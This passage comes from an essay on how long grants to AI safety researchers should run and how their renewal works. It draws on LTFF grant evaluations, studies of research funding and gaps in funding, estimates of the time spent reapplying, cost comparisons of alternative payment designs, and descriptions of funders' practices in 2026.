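| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a 30 to 40% success rate, which he found intuitively disappointing but thought might be about right for a fund that takes risks. The ratings are consistent with a wider range. Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. The share of grants that did so rises to 65% if the six he couldn't judge are excluded, and to 74% if all six are counted as successes.

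Those six matter for short grants. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of public results as a sign of failure, but he followed up and found that some people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. A manager deciding on a renewal can ask the grantee directly, but has only a few months of work to look at.

He also noticed that people with experience of the kind of work they applied to do seemed to have done significantly better. This supports the premise of a review before renewal, that past work predicts future work. But these people had their experience before the grant, so the finding doesn't show whether six months is enough to predict how well a beginner will do. A funder that relied heavily on prior experience would also favour people who could afford to start without pay.

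The evaluation has other limits. One person rated each project against his own expectations for it, so a modest project could score well. Commenters pointed out that the fund had changed a lot by 2021. Testing the value of an early review would require comparing managers' opinions of grantees after six months with an independent assessment of the same people years later, including those who didn't get a renewal.

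In the March 2024 payout report, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues described encouraging results. Joshua Clymer received $1,500 to rent computing power for his first technical AI safety project, and later published a paper and a benchmark. Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 towards a master's degree, although some managers doubted his research ideas. He produced several publications, got into four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, and graduated early enough that he didn't need all the money. But the managers chose which grants to highlight, so these cases can't be used to estimate a success rate.

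The same report describes a dispute over the work of Logan Smith, who received $40,000 for six months. The grant's stated purpose was to build language model tools to help alignment researchers, but Linchuan Zhang praised his work on sparse autoencoders. Zhang thought research on these by Anthropic and independent researchers was among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. When he circulated a draft, a senior figure in the field strongly objected, arguing that both groups had published at around the same time but only Anthropic's work gave other researchers enough evidence to make it worth extending. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted that he lacked the technical expertise to judge.

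So two well-informed people disagreed about the value of research that was already public and could be compared with closely similar work. A manager usually has less information at renewal, and one who only checked whether Smith had built the tools might have overlooked the autoencoder work. Still, the renewal decision may be easier than the one Zhang faced. The senior figure didn't dispute that the topic was promising, and a manager can decide that someone deserves another six months without knowing exactly how much their results added.

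Even productive people can have a bad six months. Sempere rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, as more successful than expected. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Later he went about a year without releasing a video, and the LTFF still gave him $121,575 for another year. The managers knew his earlier work and could be patient. If a newcomer's first grant had covered a similar gap, they would probably have had little reason to renew it.

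### Whether insecurity costs good work or good people

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) provides the best-known evidence for long, patient funding. It compares leading biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that tolerates early failure, with scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which reviews projects more often and expects more concrete proposals. The Howard Hughes scientists produced more high-impact papers and more low-impact ones, and were more likely to change the direction of their research. One would expect these results if secure funding lets scientists take more risks.

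It is hard to say how much of this was due to length, because the Howard Hughes grants were also larger and came with fewer constraints. A critic on the blog Nintil called the reported effect "perhaps too good to be true" and questioned whether a programme for a narrow elite could work on a larger scale. For AI safety, the more basic problem is that the study is little help in deciding whether to give a beginner six months or a year. The standard NIH research grant lasts four to five years, at least eight times as long as a six-month grant, and the scientists in the study had already shown what they could do.

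Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate the effect of a grant's length from the effect of its size. They surveyed professors at major American research universities, offered each a hypothetical grant of random size and length, and asked how it would change their work. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15 to 30% shifted the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

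The professors also cared much more about money than time. On average, they would give up about $50,000 of a grant to have one more year to spend the rest. Myers and Tham modelled the value of a grant as roughly

A^0.8 × D^0.2

where A is the amount and D is the duration. Doubling the money raises this value by 74%, while doubling the time raises it by only 15%.

In the survey, the extra year came with no extra money. A professor whose university pays their salary can spend the grant more slowly, but someone who lives on the grant would have to take a pay cut. Most independent researchers want a second year of pay, which the survey didn't measure, so this result doesn't mean that they care little about long grants.

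The result on tenure applies better here. If longer grants encourage risk-taking only among people with secure jobs, extending a newcomer's grant from six months to a year may not make their research much bolder. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design probably affects who applies more than how people work once they have the money. That fits the complaint that short grants deter people with families or mortgages.

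The study most relevant to newcomers, *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024), used tax and employment records to follow people in American university labs. It included only labs whose main NIH grant was eventually renewed, so refused renewals can't explain the results. In more than a fifth of these cases, the new money arrived over 30 days late. The study compared staff in the labs with late funding to staff in similar labs whose funding was not interrupted.

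In labs with only one such grant, a gap made people 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the US, an increase of about 40%. The rise was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and there was no effect for faculty. About half of the people who stopped working in the US because of a gap seem to have left the country, and most published less. Those who kept working in the US earned 20% less than colleagues whose labs had no gap. Gaps of over 90 days were no worse than shorter ones, and gaps had none of these effects in labs with several grants.

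Newcomers on AI safety grants resemble the students and postdocs more than the faculty, since few of them have another source of income. They may find well-paid work in industry more easily, so a gap in funding might hurt their earnings less, but AI safety could still lose them. The labs in the study had grants of four to five years and still lost people when the next payment was late, so the study doesn't show that short grants alone cause people to leave. It suggests that funders should worry at least as much about gaps in funding as about the length of grants.

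### How much time reapplying takes

Medical researchers in Australia spent an average of 38 days on a new grant proposal and 28 days on a resubmitted one, according to a survey by Herbert and colleagues cited in *Can't We Do Better*. For *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026) surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members at two British research councils. They estimated that applications and reviews cost 13% of the value of the grants, and that applicants bore 89% of that cost. For every £100,000 awarded, that is about £11,600 of applicants' time. Only 11% of the people they contacted replied, so the estimate is rough.

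Shorter forms help. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes an Australian health research funder whose applicants spent about seven days on each proposal. But the funder supported only 21 of 228 eligible applications over four rounds, so applicants together spent almost 80 days on proposals for each grant awarded.

AI safety funders ask for much less time from applicants. According to EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project*, people can apply in less than an hour. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* suggested spending one to two hours on the application, and offered weekly sessions for people who might overthink the form or put it off. These are the funders' own estimates, and a careful applicant may take much longer.

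If each application takes a full working day, someone on six-month grants would spend four days applying over two years, less than 1% of their working time. On three-month grants, it would still be under 2%. At 38 days per application, six-month grants would take up almost a third of their time. Application time is therefore a strong argument against short grants in academia but a weak one in AI safety, as long as the forms stay short. Looking for a backup job and worrying about the renewal decision could easily take longer than filling in the form.

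None of these studies compares short and long grants within AI safety. A funder could do this by randomly assigning successful newcomers to six-month or one-year grants, then checking a few years later who had done useful work. Telling a 50% success rate from a 40% one by the usual statistical standards would take about 385 people in each group, or 770 in all. For comparison, the LTFF made just over 820 grants of every kind from 2017 onwards, according to EA Funds. Detecting a difference between 40% and 60% would take about 95 people in each group, which several funders might manage together.

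### Four other ways to pay people

Grantees and funders who replied to Carey in 2023 suggested several alternatives to a fixed grant followed by a new application, four of which address different parts of the problem.

| Design | What the funder learns | The grantee's security | Work it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly grant that continues by default | A little every month | Little on paper, but no reapplication | Monthly updates, and someone to read them |
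| Longer grant that either side can end with notice | As much as the manager asks about | At least the notice period | One application and occasional reviews |
| Payments that taper off | Nothing extra | A known sum after the main grant ends | Very little |
| Bridge loan during a delay | Nothing extra | Protection from a late decision, but not from a refusal | A quick decision and terms for repayment |

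The main advantage of a monthly grant is that it continues unless someone stops it. When a grant requires a renewal application and the manager is too busy to read it, a good researcher may go unpaid. A monthly grant keeps paying that researcher, but it also keeps paying people whose projects aren't making progress. A funder with busy part-time managers should therefore consider which mistake is worse. A gap in pay is probably worse with a proven researcher, but an unwanted continuation may be worse with a newcomer who has a one-in-four chance of being worth another grant.

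Monthly updates also take up managers' time. A fund that spends half an hour a month on each of 100 grantees needs 50 hours a month, or about 12 hours a week, more than most LTFF managers spent on all their work for the fund. The updates would turn up work that a web search misses, but a month is a short time in research, and a manager who reacted to every slow month would make the grant very insecure.

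A longer grant with a notice period works more like a normal job. The notice period's cost depends on how many people the funder expects to let go. The proven researcher in the earlier example earns $80,000 a year and has a 95% chance of renewal. Three months' notice pay would be $20,000, but there is only a 5% chance that the funder won't renew the researcher, so the notice period adds $1,000 to the expected cost.

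For newcomers it is much more expensive. In the earlier worked example, six-month trials with an imperfect review did about 19% better than paying everyone for a year. The table shows the results if the funder also gives extra pay to everyone it turns down, while keeping the total budget at $400,000.

| Extra pay for each person turned down | Good researchers funded for a full year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.19 |
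| One month ($8,333) | 1.10 |
| Two months ($16,667) | 1.02 |
| Three months ($25,000) | 0.96 |

Paying everyone for a year funds one good researcher, so trials lose their advantage at about 2.3 months of extra pay. This assumes that the extra pay doesn't change who applies. If it attracted better candidates, it could pay for itself. For trials with three months' extra pay to match trials without it, the share of good newcomers would have to rise from 25% to about 31%. Nobody knows whether it would, but Myers and Tham's findings on grant design and who applies suggest that it's possible.

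Tapering is a cheaper version of the same idea. Under one suggestion, an organisation given $1 million for one year would automatically get $200,000 for the next. For a newcomer with $50,000 for six months, a 20% taper would add $10,000, a little over a month's pay. Trials would keep an advantage of about 8%. The grantee would know from the start that they had some time to find a job, but the funder would learn nothing more about them and would pay the same sum to someone who had stopped trying.

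Bridge loans cover the funding gaps that Tham and colleagues studied. They make most sense when the funder will probably say yes but can't decide or pay in time. A loan is dangerous for an individual, who would owe money just as their income stopped if renewal failed. It would be safer for them if the funder wrote off the loan after a refusal. Each month of bridging would then cost the funder an expected $6,250 for the newcomer with a one-in-four chance of renewal, compared with about $333 for the researcher on $80,000. Some bridge funding comes as a grant instead. *Where regrantors give*, a list of grants made by people with budgets from the funding platform Manifund, includes $100,000 of bridge funding for Lyptus Research in April 2026.

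Funders can also reduce uncertainty without spending more. In an older call for applications, EA Funds offered to tell people how hard it expected getting future funding to be, and was willing to consider longer commitments. A grantee who learns in month two that a renewal is unlikely can start looking for work right away.

### Length and renewal at funders in late 2026

The LTFF's successor makes grants of between $10,000 and $150,000 in most cases, and rarely more than $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. For someone who costs $100,000 a year, the usual range covers about five weeks to eighteen months. The launch announcement doesn't set a standard grant length or renewal rule. The fund aims to help start new projects, especially ones that could become organisations, because EA Funds thinks the field already has plenty of courses, fellowships and upskilling grants.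 Individuals can still apply, but someone who wants a third or fourth year of funding for the same research may have to look elsewhere.

Coefficient Giving, the large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, offers funding closer to the old idea of paying people to change careers. Its *Apply for funding* lists support for people at any career stage who want to work on reducing global catastrophic risks, including for graduate study, professional training and self-study. One grant length would hardly suit all of these, since a degree may take years and a period of self-study only months.

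Lightcone Commons has a fixed timetable, so the timing of a renewal is easier to work out. Oliver Habryka planned a round about every three months, with applications due two months before the recommendations. The first deadline was August 23, 2026, with recommendations due by about October 23. Anyone who applied a day late could expect an answer around January 23, five months later. Funders then have up to two months to send the money.

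To be sure of avoiding a gap in funding, a grantee has to apply by a deadline at least four months before their money runs out. Because deadlines are three months apart, the last suitable one may fall up to seven months before the money runs out. Someone on a six-month grant would have at most two months of work to show at the deadline, and possibly none. Someone on a twelve-month grant would have five to eight months. Applicants can edit their applications after submitting them, so evaluators may see some later work too.

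Funders on the platform can also support people between rounds by giving a trusted person a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the project wins in the next round goes back into the budget. If the project wins nothing, the money is not replaced. The grantee gets something like a bridge loan that they never have to repay, but they first have to find someone with a budget and persuade them. Longer-term security is harder to get, because funders can join or leave at any time, and a researcher who did well in one round may face different funders and evaluators in the next.
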